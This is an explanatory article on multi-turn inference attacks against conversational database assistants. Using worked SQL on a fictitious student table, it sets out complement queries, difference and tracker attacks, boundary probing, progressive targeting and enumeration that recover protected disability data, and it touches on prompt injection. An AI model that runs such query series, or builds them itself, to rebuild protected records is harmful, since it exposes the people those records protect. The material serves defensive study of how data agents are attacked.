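# Multi-turn attacks on conversational database assistants

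## What a conversational database assistant does and what it must protect

A conversational database assistant is a program that uses the contents of a database to answer questions asked in ordinary language. A language model turns each question into a database query, the program runs the query, and the user gets the result as a sentence, a table or a chart. The assistant stores the earlier questions in a conversation, so a user can ask a follow-up without repeating the subject. Companies use these assistants so that staff who cannot write queries can get figures themselves.

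Several large vendors sell conversational database assistants. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst* answers business questions about the data a company keeps on Snowflake. Databricks' *Genie One* finds a suitable data source, writes and runs the query, and cites the sources it used. Google Cloud's *Conversational analytics overview* describes a similar chat feature for BigQuery, Google's database service for large-scale analysis. Researchers often use the wider term "data agent". *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes a range of systems, from interfaces that translate one request into one query to systems that plan and carry out long analyses unprompted. Even with the simplest of these, people who are allowed to use the assistant are often not allowed to see everything in the database behind it.

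### One question, from words to answer

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row describes one thing, here a student, and each column holds one kind of fact about it. The table below, called students, lists eight fictitious students. Its layout follows one used for examples in *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

| id | name | class | gender | score | disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
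| 1 | Adam | 1 | M | 81 | NULL |
| 2 | Ben | 1 | M | 74 | NULL |
| 3 | Chloe | 1 | F | 58 | dyslexia |
| 4 | Dev | 1 | M | 90 | NULL |
| 5 | Ella | 2 | F | 77 | NULL |
| 6 | Finn | 2 | M | 85 | NULL |
| 7 | Gus | 2 | M | 62 | dyscalculia |
| 8 | Hana | 2 | F | 69 | NULL |

NULL marks a cell with no value. In this table it means that the school has no disability on record for the student.

Suppose a member of staff asks how many students in class 1 scored above 80. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Words Become SQL*, describe the usual path in three steps. First the program takes a prepared text, fills in the names of the tables and columns along with the user's question, and sends the whole to the language model. The model replies with a query in SQL, the standard database query language. This translation is known as text-to-SQL, and here it should produce:

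```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE class = 1 AND score > 80
```

SELECT specifies what to return, and FROM names the table. WHERE keeps only the rows that meet a condition, and COUNT(*) counts those rows. In the second step, the program runs the query. Class 1 has four students, of whom Adam and Dev scored above 80, so the database returns 2. In the third step, the program gives that number to the model, which writes something like "Two students in class 1 scored above 80." The same query with "name" in place of COUNT(*) would have returned Adam's and Dev's names.

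In SQL, a comparison with NULL is neither true nor false, and WHERE keeps only rows for which the condition is true. A query for students whose disability is not equal to "dyslexia" therefore returns only Gus and leaves out the six students with no disability on record. The condition disability IS NULL finds those six, and disability IS NOT NULL returns Chloe and Gus. COUNT(*) over the whole table gives 8, while COUNT(disability) gives 2 because it skips NULLs.

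The user might now ask, "And in class 2?" Nobody could translate that into a query without knowing the earlier question. Cortex Analyst therefore sends the model the history along with each new question. The history is the earlier turns of the same conversation, and a turn is one user question together with the assistant's query and answer. The model then rewrites the follow-up as a complete question, in this case "How many students in class 2 scored above 80?" The answer is 1, for Finn. The model stores nothing between requests, so it has to process the full history again every time.

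According to Snowflake's documentation, that history contains the earlier questions and SQL but not the results. If a user asks for a list of products and then for the revenue of "the second product", Cortex Analyst has no access to that list. The user has seen it, so in a design like this the user has a fuller record of what the conversation has disclosed than the model does.

### The rule, and why it is hard to enforce

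The school's one rule is that nobody may learn the name or id of a student with a disability. Such a rule is a security constraint, which specifies the data, or combination of data, that the user may not learn. This one protects very little of the table. Staff may see class lists and scores, how many students have a disability, and which disabilities the school has on record. They may not learn that the students concerned are Chloe and Gus, in rows 3 and 7.

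Liu and colleagues sort security constraints by how much of the table they cover:

- A column constraint closes a whole column, for instance by forbidding all access to the disability column.
- A row constraint closes every record that meets some condition, such as everything about Gus.
- A combined constraint closes only a pairing. Users may see names, and they may see disabilities, but they may not find out which name goes with which disability.

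The school's rule is the combined kind. In Liu and colleagues' data format, a constraint has a description, a list of target columns and a qualifying condition. For the school's rule, the target columns are name and id, and the condition is that the disability cell is not NULL.

Column constraints are the easiest to enforce. A program can refuse any query that mentions the disability column, or an administrator can withdraw permission to read it, though either method also blocks harmless statistics about disability. For a row constraint, the database can leave out the closed rows before it computes anything, but this gives a wrong average for class 2. In both cases, the software can enforce the constraint by examining each query on its own.

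Neither method suits the school. Closing the name column would leave teachers without class lists. Hiding the rows of students with a disability would be worse, because Chloe and Gus would disappear from every list and anyone who knows the two classes would notice who was missing.

Looking for the two columns together does not work well either. Consider this query:

```sql
SELECT name FROM students WHERE disability IS NOT NULL
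```

This query returns only names, so a checker that looked only at the output columns would allow it. But it breaks the rule because its WHERE clause selects exactly the students whom the rule protects. If COUNT(name) replaces name, the query still mentions both columns, but it returns the number 2 and identifies nobody. A checker that blocked every query with both columns would reject this one too, even though it is safe to answer. This error is called a false refusal.

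Combined constraints are the hardest of the three kinds to enforce because a user can get the two halves of the pairing in separate answers, a weakness the other two kinds mostly lack. In a complement query, for example, the user asks for everyone, then for everyone outside the protected group, and identifies the group by subtraction. Each query is acceptable by itself. To enforce the rule, the assistant would have to judge what the user knows after several answers, which it cannot determine from the latest query alone.

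### The decision before each answer

Researchers have turned this judgement into a defined task. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SecureSQL*, built a set of test conversations in which a model receives the names of the tables and columns, a security constraint in plain English, and a chat history. The model must decide whether answering would leak sensitive information. If so, it issues a warning, and otherwise it supplies the SQL. Liu and colleagues, a team that shares two members with the first, write the same task as a function of four inputs:

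- D, the schema, which lists the tables and columns but not their contents
- C, the security constraints, written in ordinary language
- H, the history, made up of earlier questions and the SQL for each
- Q, the current question

```
f(D, H, C, Q) = SQLGen(D, H, Q)   if Safe(D, H, C, Q)
              = refusal           otherwise
```

Safe stands for the judgement that answering will not leak protected data, and SQLGen for ordinary text-to-SQL. The constraints C are not an input to SQLGen, so they do not affect how the model writes the query. The definition allows only a full answer or none, which rules out a rounded figure or a partial answer. The safety judgement does depend on H, so the correct response to the same words can change during a conversation. For example, the second half of a complement query is harmless to answer if the user has not asked the first.

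Song and colleagues count as a leak any results that may "directly or indirectly expose sensitive data". The indirect cases are inference attacks, in which a user works out protected data from answers that do not state it.

Of the four inputs, H contains no results, as in Cortex Analyst, and D contains no rows. Yet whether an answer exposes someone's private information often depends on the rows. Class 1 has one student with a disability. If it had twelve, the schema would be the same, but a statistic about the group would reveal much less about any one student. Keeping the data out of the check protects privacy, which is why Song and colleagues denied database access to a second model they tried as a guard over the first. But the checker then has to estimate a risk without the numbers that determine it.

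Even the schema can be sensitive. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that table and column names reveal what an organisation records about people. In a school's database, a column called "disability" shows that the school keeps such records, even if no one has asked about a student.

### Who the attacker is

The attacker considered here is an ordinary user with legitimate access, such as a teaching assistant at the school. They see only the assistant's answers, have no database password, and cannot change the model, the program or the rule. But they can plan a series of questions in advance, spread it over many turns, write down every answer and do arithmetic on paper.

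*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security study of six systems, includes nearly the same attacker, a malicious or compromised internal user who submits questions over several turns and observes the responses. Song and colleagues also allow for outside knowledge. In their example, a user who already knows that a person is either 31 or 41 needs only one yes-or-no answer to learn which. This is realistic for a school, where a teaching assistant knows most of the students by sight.

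The same systems face two other kinds of attack. In prompt injection, the user writes text intended to make the model disregard its instructions. In a planted-text attack, someone who can add data to the database stores malicious instructions there, and the model follows them when it later reads that data, perhaps while answering another user.

In an inference attack, every question means what it appears to mean and every query does what the user asked, so a filter for suspicious wording finds nothing. The attacker also doesn't need to exploit the other places where Lahjouji and Colaco show that data agents can leak, such as intermediate results and stored memory.

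### One account for everyone

Databases have had their own protections since long before language models. Each person connects through an account with specific permissions. The school's administrator could give the teaching assistant an account that cannot read the disability column. If the teaching assistant connected directly and queried that column, the database would reject the query.

A conversational assistant can remove this protection by accident. In many deployments, the program connects through a shared service account, which belongs to the software rather than to a person. This account needs enough permissions to serve the most privileged user, so it can usually read far more than most users may. The database checks each query against the service account's permissions and has no information about who typed the question. Wang and colleagues list this among eight vulnerabilities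 of data agents, and note that an attacker can ask for tables that their own account could not open. At the school, only the model's judgement of what is safe would then protect the disability column.

Some evidence suggests that accounts with broad permissions are common. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public connectors between databases and AI systems, built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving AI systems access to outside tools. In 207 of them (81.5%), the set-up instructions called for more permissions than the code appeared to need. Forty-seven called for complete control of the database, though 31 of those contained only commands to read data or add rows. One connector's instructions recommended an account with full privileges to read three tables of technical information.

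These figures come from instructions and source code, so they do not show how organisations configured their live systems. They also don't quite match the school's problem, because Ma and colleagues compared kinds of operation (reading, changing data, administering the database) and did not examine whose records an account could read. An account limited to reading would pass their comparison but could still return every student's name and disability from the students table. The study does show how readily developers ask for a more powerful account than they need.

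The commercial products named above control access more carefully. Databricks states that queries in Genie One run under the user's identity, so the user's permissions apply, including row filters and column masks. Google Cloud also limits its assistant to data the user may access, and does not let it change anything. Snowflake applies its existing role-based permissions to the SQL that Cortex Analyst generates. With controls like these, the teaching assistant cannot use the software to read a column they do not have permission to see.

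The school's rule is still hard to enforce. A staff member who may read names and also request statistics about disability passes every permission check with every query. Privileges and row-level filters can narrow what that person can ask, but they apply to each query separately.

A shared account also makes it harder to trace one person's careful series of questions, because the database logs every query under the same account name, mixed with everyone else's. Some products partly solve this. Google Cloud, for example, labels the queries its assistant runs with a conversation identifier, so an administrator can reconstruct the series afterwards. But the identifier changes when the user starts a new conversation.

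## Complement queries: finding the hidden group by subtraction

The shortest series of questions that breaks the school's rule takes two turns. A user asks for the names of all the students, then for the names of the students with no disability on record. In SQL, this is essentially the pair of queries with which Liu and colleagues illustrate a complement query:

```sql
SELECT name FROM students
SELECT name FROM students WHERE disability IS NULL
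```

The query with no condition returns all eight names. The query with the condition returns Adam, Ben, Dev, Ella, Finn and Hana. Crossing those six off the full list leaves Chloe and Gus, whose names the rule protects. The full list includes them but contains nothing about disability, and the shorter list omits them.

The operation is set difference. If S is the set of all students and P is the protected group, the two answers are S and S \ P, which means everyone in S who is not in P. The user then computes:

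```
S \ (S \ P) = P
{all eight} \ {Adam, Ben, Dev, Ella, Finn, Hana} = {Chloe, Gus}
```

Anyone who has two of the three lists (everyone, the protected group, the rest) can work out the third. A school that hands out the list of everyone and the list of the rest has therefore given away the protected list, even if it forbids anyone to ask for it.

SQL can do the subtraction with the keyword EXCEPT, but then one query would return exactly Chloe and Gus, and a checker might notice. A user who subtracts on paper leaves no such query to inspect. The method needs a condition that splits the table into people inside and outside the group, so the complement queries in Liu and colleagues' synthetic data all involve row or combined constraints, never column constraints.

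The user can ask the two questions in either order. If they already have the six names, answering a request for a plain class list, which teachers make every day, reveals the hidden group. To keep the rule, the assistant would have to keep refusing this user the class list. The user may also already know the class list from a noticeboard or from memory. They then need to ask only for the six names, and the class list never appears in the conversation.

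Lahjouji and Colaco call it inference when a single response lets someone deduce a hidden fact, and compositional leakage when the disclosure takes two or more responses. A complement query can be either, depending on what the user already knew.

### When the subtraction gives the right answer

Both lists have to be complete for the subtraction to work. If the assistant leaves Gus out of the full list, the user never finds him. If it leaves Hana out of the list of students with no disability, the user wrongly concludes that she has one. The user can partly check for such omissions because staff are allowed to ask how many students have a disability. The answer is 2, which matches the number of names left over.

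Crossing off names works reliably only if each name is unique. If the school had a second Adam, who did have a disability, crossing off "Adam" would remove both boys. If the answers printed a name once per student, Adam would still appear twice in the full list and once in the list of students without disabilities, so the user would know that one of the two has a disability, but not which one. Asking for ids as well as names removes the ambiguity.

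The data must not change between the turns. If Hana left the school after the user got the full list but before the next question, the subtraction would wrongly add her to the protected group. In a conversation the two questions can be seconds apart, so this condition is easy to meet.

The assistant is most likely to spoil the result by mishandling NULL values. Suppose the user tries to find out who has dyslexia by asking for everyone who does not. If the assistant carelessly translates this into a "not equal to" filter, the query drops the NULL rows and returns only Gus. Subtracting Gus from the full list leaves seven names, six of them wrong. The faulty answer also breaks the rule even before the subtraction, since it names a student with a disability when the question seemed to ask for students without one.

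The documentation for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, recommends a different comparison for such cases:

```sql
SELECT name FROM students WHERE disability IS DISTINCT FROM 'dyslexia'
```

This returns everyone except Chloe, so the user can now learn her diagnosis as well as her name by subtraction. Honest users want complete lists and correct handling of NULL, but both also make complement queries more reliable. An assistant that gets better at text-to-SQL therefore becomes easier to attack this way, unless its safety checks improve too.

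### The same subtraction with totals

A complement query is a form of difference attack, which compares two answers whose scopes differ by one or a few people. The answers can be numbers as well as lists. In an example from the AWS documentation, the sales department's salaries total 1,000,000 with Jane and 950,000 without her, so Jane earns 50,000. Wang and colleagues describe the same weakness in data agents. In their example, an attacker asks for the total tax over all regions, then for the total without a region that has only one taxpayer.

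The problem is much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers studied statistical databases, which release counts, totals and averages about groups but are supposed to keep individual records confidential. Hoffman and Miller published a simple method for extracting personal details from counts in 1970, and Palme showed in 1974 that it also works with sums. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that such methods succeed because every statistic contains "small vestiges" of the records behind it, and someone who collects enough statistics can reconstruct a record.

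To follow that work on the student table, suppose the school now also keeps individual scores confidential, and the assistant gives out only counts and totals. A user who wants Chloe's score could ask for the total score of the girls in class 1. Chloe is the only girl in that class, so the answer would be her score, 58. The natural defence is to set a minimum group size, so that the program refuses any question about fewer than k people.

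A lower limit alone is not enough. The total for all eight students is 596, and the total for everyone except the girls in class 1 is 538. Both groups are large, and the difference is again 58. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, therefore studied a rule with an upper limit as well. In a database of n records, the program answers only if

```
k ≤ number of people in the group ≤ n − k
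```

With n = 8 and k = 2, the program answers questions about groups of two to six students. It refuses questions about Chloe alone, the other seven students, or the whole school.

### The tracker

This stricter rule fails too. A tracker is a group that the program will answer questions about and that a user can combine with other groups to work out an answer the program refuses to give. Denning and colleagues credit Jan Schlörer with the earliest version, the individual tracker.

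An individual tracker starts from a description that fits only the target and that the user can split into two parts. Chloe is the only girl in class 1, so the parts are "in class 1" (A) and "girl" (B). The tracker is everyone who fits A but not B, which here means the boys in class 1. For any total q:

```
q(A and B) = q(A) − q(A and not B)
        58 = 303  − 245
```

Class 1 has four students and three of them are boys, so both questions are within the limits. Subtracting the counts in the same way, 4 − 3 = 1, confirms that exactly one person fits the description.

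Schlörer used counts to test whether a known person has some further characteristic, and in that form the method breaks the school's original rule. With k = 2, the program refuses to say how many students in class 1 have a disability, because only one does. The user instead asks how many students in class 1 are boys, and then how many are boys or have a disability on record:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students
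WHERE class = 1 AND gender = 'M'

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students
WHERE class = 1 AND (gender = 'M' OR disability IS NOT NULL)
```

The answers are 3 and 4. The extra student must be a girl in class 1 with a disability, and that can only be Chloe. If the second answer had been 3, the user would have learned that Chloe has no disability. Both counts cover at least three students, but by comparing them the user has learned what the school meant to withhold.

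Sometimes the groups that the user needs are too small for the program to answer questions about them. The user can then add the same irrelevant people to both groups, a device that Denning and colleagues call a mask. Suppose the user wants Ella's score. She and Hana are the only girls in class 2, and the program would refuse a question about Hana alone. It will give the total for class 1 plus both girls (six students, 449) and the total for class 1 plus Hana (five students, 372). Subtracting the second total from the first gives Ella's score, 77.

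An individual tracker works for one person, and the user has to know something about that person beforehand. Denning and colleagues' main contribution was the general tracker, a single group that works for everybody in the database. Any group T will do if it has at least 2k and at most n − 2k members. In the student table that means exactly four, and class 1 has four. For any group C that is too small to ask about:

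```
q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(all)
```

T and "not T" together include each student once. Adding C to both halves makes the program count C's members one extra time, and subtracting the total for the whole school leaves only that extra. The upper limit rules out asking for q(all) directly, but the user can get it by adding q(T) and q(not T). With T as class 1 and C as Chloe, the user needs these totals:

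| Group | Students | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| class 1 (T) | 4 | 303 |
| class 2 (not T) | 4 | 293 |
| Chloe or class 1 | 4 | 303 |
| Chloe or class 2 | 5 | 351 |

The whole school's total is 303 + 293 = 596, and Chloe's score is 303 + 351 − 596 = 58. The same tracker works for Gus. "Gus or class 1" totals 365 and "Gus or class 2" totals 293, so his score is 365 + 293 − 596 = 62.

Chloe is in class 1, so "Chloe or class 1" is just class 1, and the calculation reduces to 351 − 293, which is an ordinary difference attack on two groups that differ by one student.

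### Why minimum group sizes fail

A minimum group size applies only to the groups a user asks about. The program doesn't check the size of the difference between two groups, which can be one person even when each group has thousands of members. Subtracting one answer from the other can then reveal information about that person.

Raising k does not solve this. A general tracker cannot exist once k is more than a quarter of n, but Denning and colleagues describe a double tracker, built from two groups, that can work until k reaches a third of n. Individual trackers often still work above that limit. With k = 3, the school's program would answer only questions about three, four or five students, which rules out both general and double trackers. But class 1 has four students, three of them boys, so 303 − 245 still gives Chloe's score.

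With k = 4, every group must have exactly four members, and no permitted group is another one plus a single person. Five questions are still enough if the user can list students by name. The total for class 1 is 303. The user then asks for the total of Ella, Finn and Gus together with each student in class 1 in turn:

- with Adam, 305
- with Ben, 298
- with Chloe, 282
- with Dev, 314

These four totals add up to 1,199. That sum includes each student in class 1 once, which accounts for 303, and the trio four times. The trio's total is therefore (1,199 − 303) / 4 = 224, and Chloe's score is 282 − 224 = 58. Yet the program would refuse to give a teacher the average score of the school's boys, because there are five of them. Denning and colleagues concluded more generally that severe limits on group size can make a database useless for statistics without making its records secure.

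Larger databases usually have many trackers. With 1,000 records and k = 10, any group of 20 to 980 people is a general tracker. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker always exists if the database has at least 4k records and they fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. They also report Schlörer's calculation that when every value of a characteristic is equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. Real data are less even, and Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases. Their evidence still suggests that the difficulty of finding a tracker would not stop an attacker.

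Databases still use minimum group sizes. Snowflake's *Aggregation policies* let an administrator set a minimum, and the database merges smaller groups into a single remainder group. This blocks direct questions about one person and prevents some accidental disclosures. However, AWS warns in its documentation that a threshold applied to each query does not address difference attacks. It recommends limiting total access and using differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to answers.

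Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, complained that even the sophisticated access controls of their day had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Wang and colleagues found the same gap in data agents in 2026, where policies check one tool call at a time and do not track what the whole session has disclosed. In databases, query auditing addresses this gap by checking each new question against the answers already given.

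Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot both give exact statistics about every group a user might choose and keep every individual's data completely secret, so its owner has to limit the statistics or accept some loss of secrecy.

### From one person to the whole column

A user can also recover an entire column by combining many answers, without ever asking about two groups that differ by one person. Take the school's original rule again, with no minimum group size. Staff may see classes, genders and scores, and may ask how many students have a disability. A user asks for that count in four different groups, and after each answer works out which pairs of students could be the two with a disability:

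| Group | Students with a disability | Pairs that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| whole school | 2 | 28 |
| class 1 | 1 | 16 |
| boys | 1 | 8 |
| students who scored below 70 | 2 | 1 |

After four counts, only Chloe and Gus are left.

These counts are exact. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied databases that add errors to their answers. Each person's secret is one bit, such as 1 for a disability and 0 for none. The attacker chooses a subset of people and asks how many 1s it contains, and the reply may differ from the truth by up to a fixed amount. Dinur and Nissim proved that if the attacker asks enough questions and the errors are small enough, an efficient program can recover nearly all of the bits.

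The program treats each bit as an unknown number between 0 and 1. Every reply adds the constraint that the unknowns in that subset must add up to the reported count, within the permitted error. The program then uses linear programming, a standard technique, to find numbers that satisfy all the constraints, and rounds each to 0 or 1. This works because a guess that is wrong about many people will, for some subsets, give a count too far from the reported one to satisfy the constraint.

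"Small enough" means well below the square root of n. In a database of 10,000 people the square root is 100, so an error of five or ten in each count offers little protection against an attacker who can keep asking. Sources differ on how many questions are enough. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) gives on the order of n log n random questions, and a survey, *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023), gives n log² n. For 10,000 people, either means at least tens of thousands of questions. An attacker who could ask about every possible subset could tolerate much larger errors, up to a small fraction of n, but the number of subsets doubles with each person added.

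The theorem also requires that the attacker can pick out arbitrary subsets, which usually means knowing who is in the database, and that every error stays within the bound. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that an attacker cannot always pin down a single database, because several may fit the same published statistics. In the student table, for example, sixteen pairs still fit after the counts for the whole school and class 1. This objection is stronger for a fixed publication, such as a census table, than for an assistant, because a user left with sixteen possibilities can ask another question.

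The method has also worked against a real query system. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, used it on Diffix, which added noise to its answers and suppressed low counts. They found that the attack's accuracy depends on the size of the dataset, the size of the errors and the number of questions.

No one will type tens of thousands of questions into a chat window, though a script could send them. A human user is more likely to attempt a difference attack, which needs only two or three exact answers. Dinur and Nissim's result matters more to designers of the defence, because it shows that adding a little noise to each answer won't protect the data if users can ask unlimited questions.

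### What a language interface changes

In 1979, a questioner had to write logical formulas in a query language. With a conversational database assistant, neither attackers nor honest users need to do this. Anyone at the school could type "How many students in class 1 are boys or have a disability on record?", though it is a slightly odd question.

The user can also ask for the same group in many ways. "The boys in class 1", "class 1 without the girls" and "Adam, Ben and Dev" all select the same three rows. A checker that looks for suspicious wording would have to recognise these as equivalent, and the next user may describe the group differently again. Comparing the rows each query selects would be more reliable, but a checker without access to the data cannot do this.

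The language interface makes the attack harder in one respect: instead of specifying in SQL exactly which rows count, the attacker depends on the model's translation and may never see the query. If the model drops the NULL rows, the attacker may subtract the wrong list without noticing. Rephrasing the question and comparing the counts would expose many such mistakes.

Subtracting the boys in Class 1 from the whole class leaves Chloe's 58 whether the user asks in SQL or in English, so the results of 1979 and 2003 apply to any assistant that gives exact answers about groups the user chooses. A model can learn to recognise a complement query and refuse to complete it, and some models do so far more often than others. But once the user has both exact answers, they can calculate the third themselves.

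With more autonomous systems, the user may not have to do the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks in which the user issues the queries step by step from attacks in which the user states one broad goal and the agent breaks it into permitted queries, runs them and combines the results. In the second kind, all the queries run within a single turn, so a check that compares the user's latest question with their earlier ones has no earlier questions to use.

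## Other ways to combine permitted answers

The complement query is one of nine types of unsafe conversation that Liu and colleagues distinguish. They drew up the list by working out how common SQL constructions can get around a security constraint, then used it to generate conversations for training and testing models. A tenth type covers safe conversations, so that a test can also detect false refusals. Their list extends the five categories of Song and colleagues, who put every attack based on common sense or arithmetic under "reasoning".

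| Type | What the user does | Turns | How the user gets the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Asks for the protected data outright | One | Reads it in the answer |
| Prompt injection | Adds text meant to cancel the security constraint, then asks outright | One or more | Reads it in the answer |
| Complement query | Asks for everyone, and for everyone outside the protected group | Two | Subtracts one list from the other |
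| Boundary probing | Asks the same question about two ranges that differ slightly at one end | Two | Compares the two answers |
| Aggregation inference | Asks for sums, counts or averages | Two or three | Does arithmetic on them |
| Progressive targeting | Gets a harmless detail about a protected person, then asks whom it fits | Two | Looks up the shared detail |
| Extreme-value ordering | Asks about the highest or lowest record | Two | Matches answers about the same record |
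| Brute-force enumeration | Tries many ids or values in turn | Several | Notes which guess succeeds |
| Attention redirection | Places unrelated questions among those of another attack | Several | Uses the other attack's method |
| Safe | Asks for data that nobody can link to a person | One or more | There is no secret to get |

Direct attacks and prompt injections end in a plain request for the protected data, so the user doesn't have to infer anything. Attention redirection disguises another attack. In the remaining types, complement queries and five others, the user infers the data by combining permitted answers. Unless otherwise noted, the examples below use the school's original rule, which protects only the names and ids of students with a disability.

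### Moving a boundary

In boundary probing, the user asks for the disabilities on record in one range of ids, then extends the range by one:

```sql
SELECT disability FROM students
WHERE disability IS NOT NULL AND id BETWEEN 1 AND 6

SELECT disability FROM students
WHERE disability IS NOT NULL AND id BETWEEN 1 AND 7
```

When the user asks about students with ids 1 to 6, the assistant answers "dyslexia". For ids 1 to 7, it answers "dyslexia, dyscalculia". The second question adds only student 7, so student 7 has dyscalculia, and any class list with ids shows that this is Gus. The user supplied the ids in the questions, and neither answer contains a name or an id.

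In one kind of difference attack, the user changes where a range of ids ends. They can find the right boundary by repeated halving, so they don't need to know it in advance. For example, if the count of students with a disability is 1 for ids 1 to 4, 0 for ids 1 to 2, and 1 for ids 1 to 3, then student 3 has a disability. In a school of 1,000, about ten counts would find a student this way.

Counts are also more reliable than lists here. If Gus had dyslexia as well, an assistant might summarise the two rows for ids 1 to 7 as "dyslexia". The answer would look the same as before, and the user would wrongly conclude that student 7 has no disability.

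Song and colleagues include a version with averages. Their rule protects the number of employees in each department of an organisation. The user asks for the average number of employees in the departments ranked 10 to 15, then in those ranked 10 to 14. If each rank has one department, the averages cover six departments and five, so:

```
employees in the department ranked 15
  = 6 × (average for 10 to 15) − 5 × (average for 10 to 14)
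```

The same calculation would reveal Chloe's score if the school kept scores confidential. Students 1 to 3 average 71 and students 1 and 2 average 77.5, so Chloe's score is 3 × 71 − 2 × 77.5 = 58. Rounding limits this method because the user multiplies any rounding error by the size of the group. In a group of 1,000, an average rounded to one decimal place leaves the total uncertain by up to 50 either way.

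An attack can belong to two types in Liu and colleagues' scheme, because some types describe the form of the questions and others describe the arithmetic. The departments example would count as boundary probing because the user moves the end of a range, and as aggregation inference because the answers are averages.

### Arithmetic on totals

Liu and colleagues illustrate aggregation inference with sums of id numbers. The user asks for the sum of the ids of all students with a disability and how many there are. Then the user asks for the average id of the same students without the lowest scorer:

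```sql
SELECT SUM(id), COUNT(*) FROM students
WHERE disability IS NOT NULL

WITH top_scorers AS (
  SELECT id, score FROM students
  WHERE disability IS NOT NULL
  ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 1
)
SELECT AVG(id) FROM top_scorers
```

At the school, the sum is 10 and the count is 2. The limit is one less than the count, so the average covers only the higher scorer and is 7. Chloe's id is therefore 10 − 7 = 3.

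But the average of one id is that id, so the reply "7" identifies Gus before the user subtracts anything. With only two students in the protected group, this is partly a direct attack. The method needs three or more students to work as intended. Suppose Ella, student 5, also had a disability on record. The three ids would then sum to 15, and the top two scorers' ids would average 6. The lowest scorer's id would be 15 − 2 × 6 = 3, which is again Chloe's. Neither reply identifies anyone on its own, since an average of 6 fits students 5 and 7 but also students 4 and 8.

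Staff have little honest reason to add up id numbers, so a checker could treat such a question as suspicious. But someone reviewing the school's support for students with disabilities might well ask for their average score, which is 60. There are two such students, so their scores total 120. Staff are allowed to see everyone's score, and the only two that add up to 120 are Chloe's 58 and Gus's 62, so staff can work out that Chloe and Gus have disabilities.

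These are the two lowest scores in the school, which helps the user because every other pair has a higher total. In a large school, many pairs would share the same average, and the user would need more statistics to choose between them.

### Looking up a shared detail

Progressive targeting requires no arithmetic. The user asks for the scores and disabilities of the students who have one, then asks who got one of those scores:

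```sql
SELECT score, disability FROM students
WHERE disability IS NOT NULL

SELECT name FROM students WHERE score = 58
```

The first result has two rows, 58 with dyslexia and 62 with dyscalculia, and contains no name or id. The second result is "Chloe". An assistant would probably refuse to return names beside disabilities in one query, but here the user has performed a database join by hand, combining rows from two results that share a value.

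Complement queries need complete lists, while progressive targeting needs only a detail that few people share. All eight students have different scores, so a score is enough to identify any of them. Class and gender together work less well. They single out Chloe, the only girl in class 1, but class 2 has two boys, so the user could not tell Gus from Finn.

The school's security constraint lists two target columns, name and id, and a checker that protects only those will allow the query for scores and disabilities. Adding score to the constraint would stop this attack but not the one that uses class and gender to find Chloe. The school would have to look at the rows to list every combination of columns that can identify someone, and the checker cannot look at them.

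Extreme-value ordering can work in the same way. The user asks for the lowest score among students with a disability, which is 58, and then asks who has the lowest score in the school and what it is. The answer is Chloe, with 58, so the user can infer that she has a disability. Neither question contains a particular id or score, so a filter that looks for specific values finds nothing. Liu and colleagues required the model that wrote their examples of this type to leave all constants out of the queries.

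This works only because the lowest scorer in the whole school happens to have a disability. It would not identify Gus. The user can learn that 62 is the highest score among students with a disability, but then has to ask who scored 62, which is progressive targeting again.

### Trying every possibility

In brute-force enumeration, the user asks for the disability of student 1, then student 2, and so on. The first two answers are NULL and the third is "dyslexia". Denning and colleagues had terms for both outcomes. A positive compromise is learning a confidential value that someone has, and a negative compromise is learning a value that they do not have.

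The school's rule protects only students with a disability, so a single negative answer does not break it. Six negative answers together do, because they leave only students 3 and 7. This is a complement query carried out one student at a time. The assistant cannot solve the problem by refusing only the two questions with sensitive answers, since the refusals would reveal which students are protected. A checker without access to the rows avoids this mistake because it cannot distinguish student 3 from student 4 and has to treat all eight questions alike.

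The user can also guess values for one known person until a count confirms one. In an example from Denning and colleagues, the questioner knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. They ask how many female computer science professors earn $25,000 and get 0, then ask about $15,000 and get 1, so Dodd earns $15,000. Denning and colleagues point out that subtracting sums is much more efficient because it gives the salary at once.

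A user can guess faster by asking about ranges. If the school kept scores confidential, a user could ask how many girls in class 1 scored above 50. The answer is 1, so Chloe, the only girl in class 1, scored above 50. Each further threshold can halve the remaining range, and seven answers are enough to determine any whole-number score from 0 to 100, even if none of them reveals it alone.

For enumeration, unlike their other types, Liu and colleagues told the model generating the examples that the guesses need not succeed. A conversation of this type can therefore count as unsafe even if every answer is empty. Their training conversations have only one to three turns, so an example labelled "brute-force" contains at most three guesses. Such examples test whether a model recognises the start of a search, but a real search would last far longer.

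### Attacks that need only one question

Liu and colleagues classify both extreme-value ordering and brute-force enumeration as multi-turn attacks. In their own examples, one question is already enough. Their example of extreme-value ordering begins with a query that, at the school, would give the same answer as this shorter one:

```sql
SELECT name FROM students
WHERE disability IS NOT NULL
ORDER BY score LIMIT 1
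```

One query in the example returns the name of the lowest-scoring student with a disability, Chloe. The other returns her diagnosis. Liu and colleagues explain the leak by saying that the user can match the two answers, but the first answer breaks the rule by itself because it reveals that Chloe has a disability. The second answer adds only the diagnosis.

Their enumeration example has the same weakness. The attacker asks for the disability of one student after another, and the first answer that is not NULL discloses a protected id. The earlier questions contribute nothing to that disclosure.

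A longer example, meant to show how a model should reason about safety, involves a rule that protects clinicians' email addresses. The user first asks for the name and access level of the clinician with the longest user name, then for that clinician's email address. The second question would break the rule even if the user asked it first.

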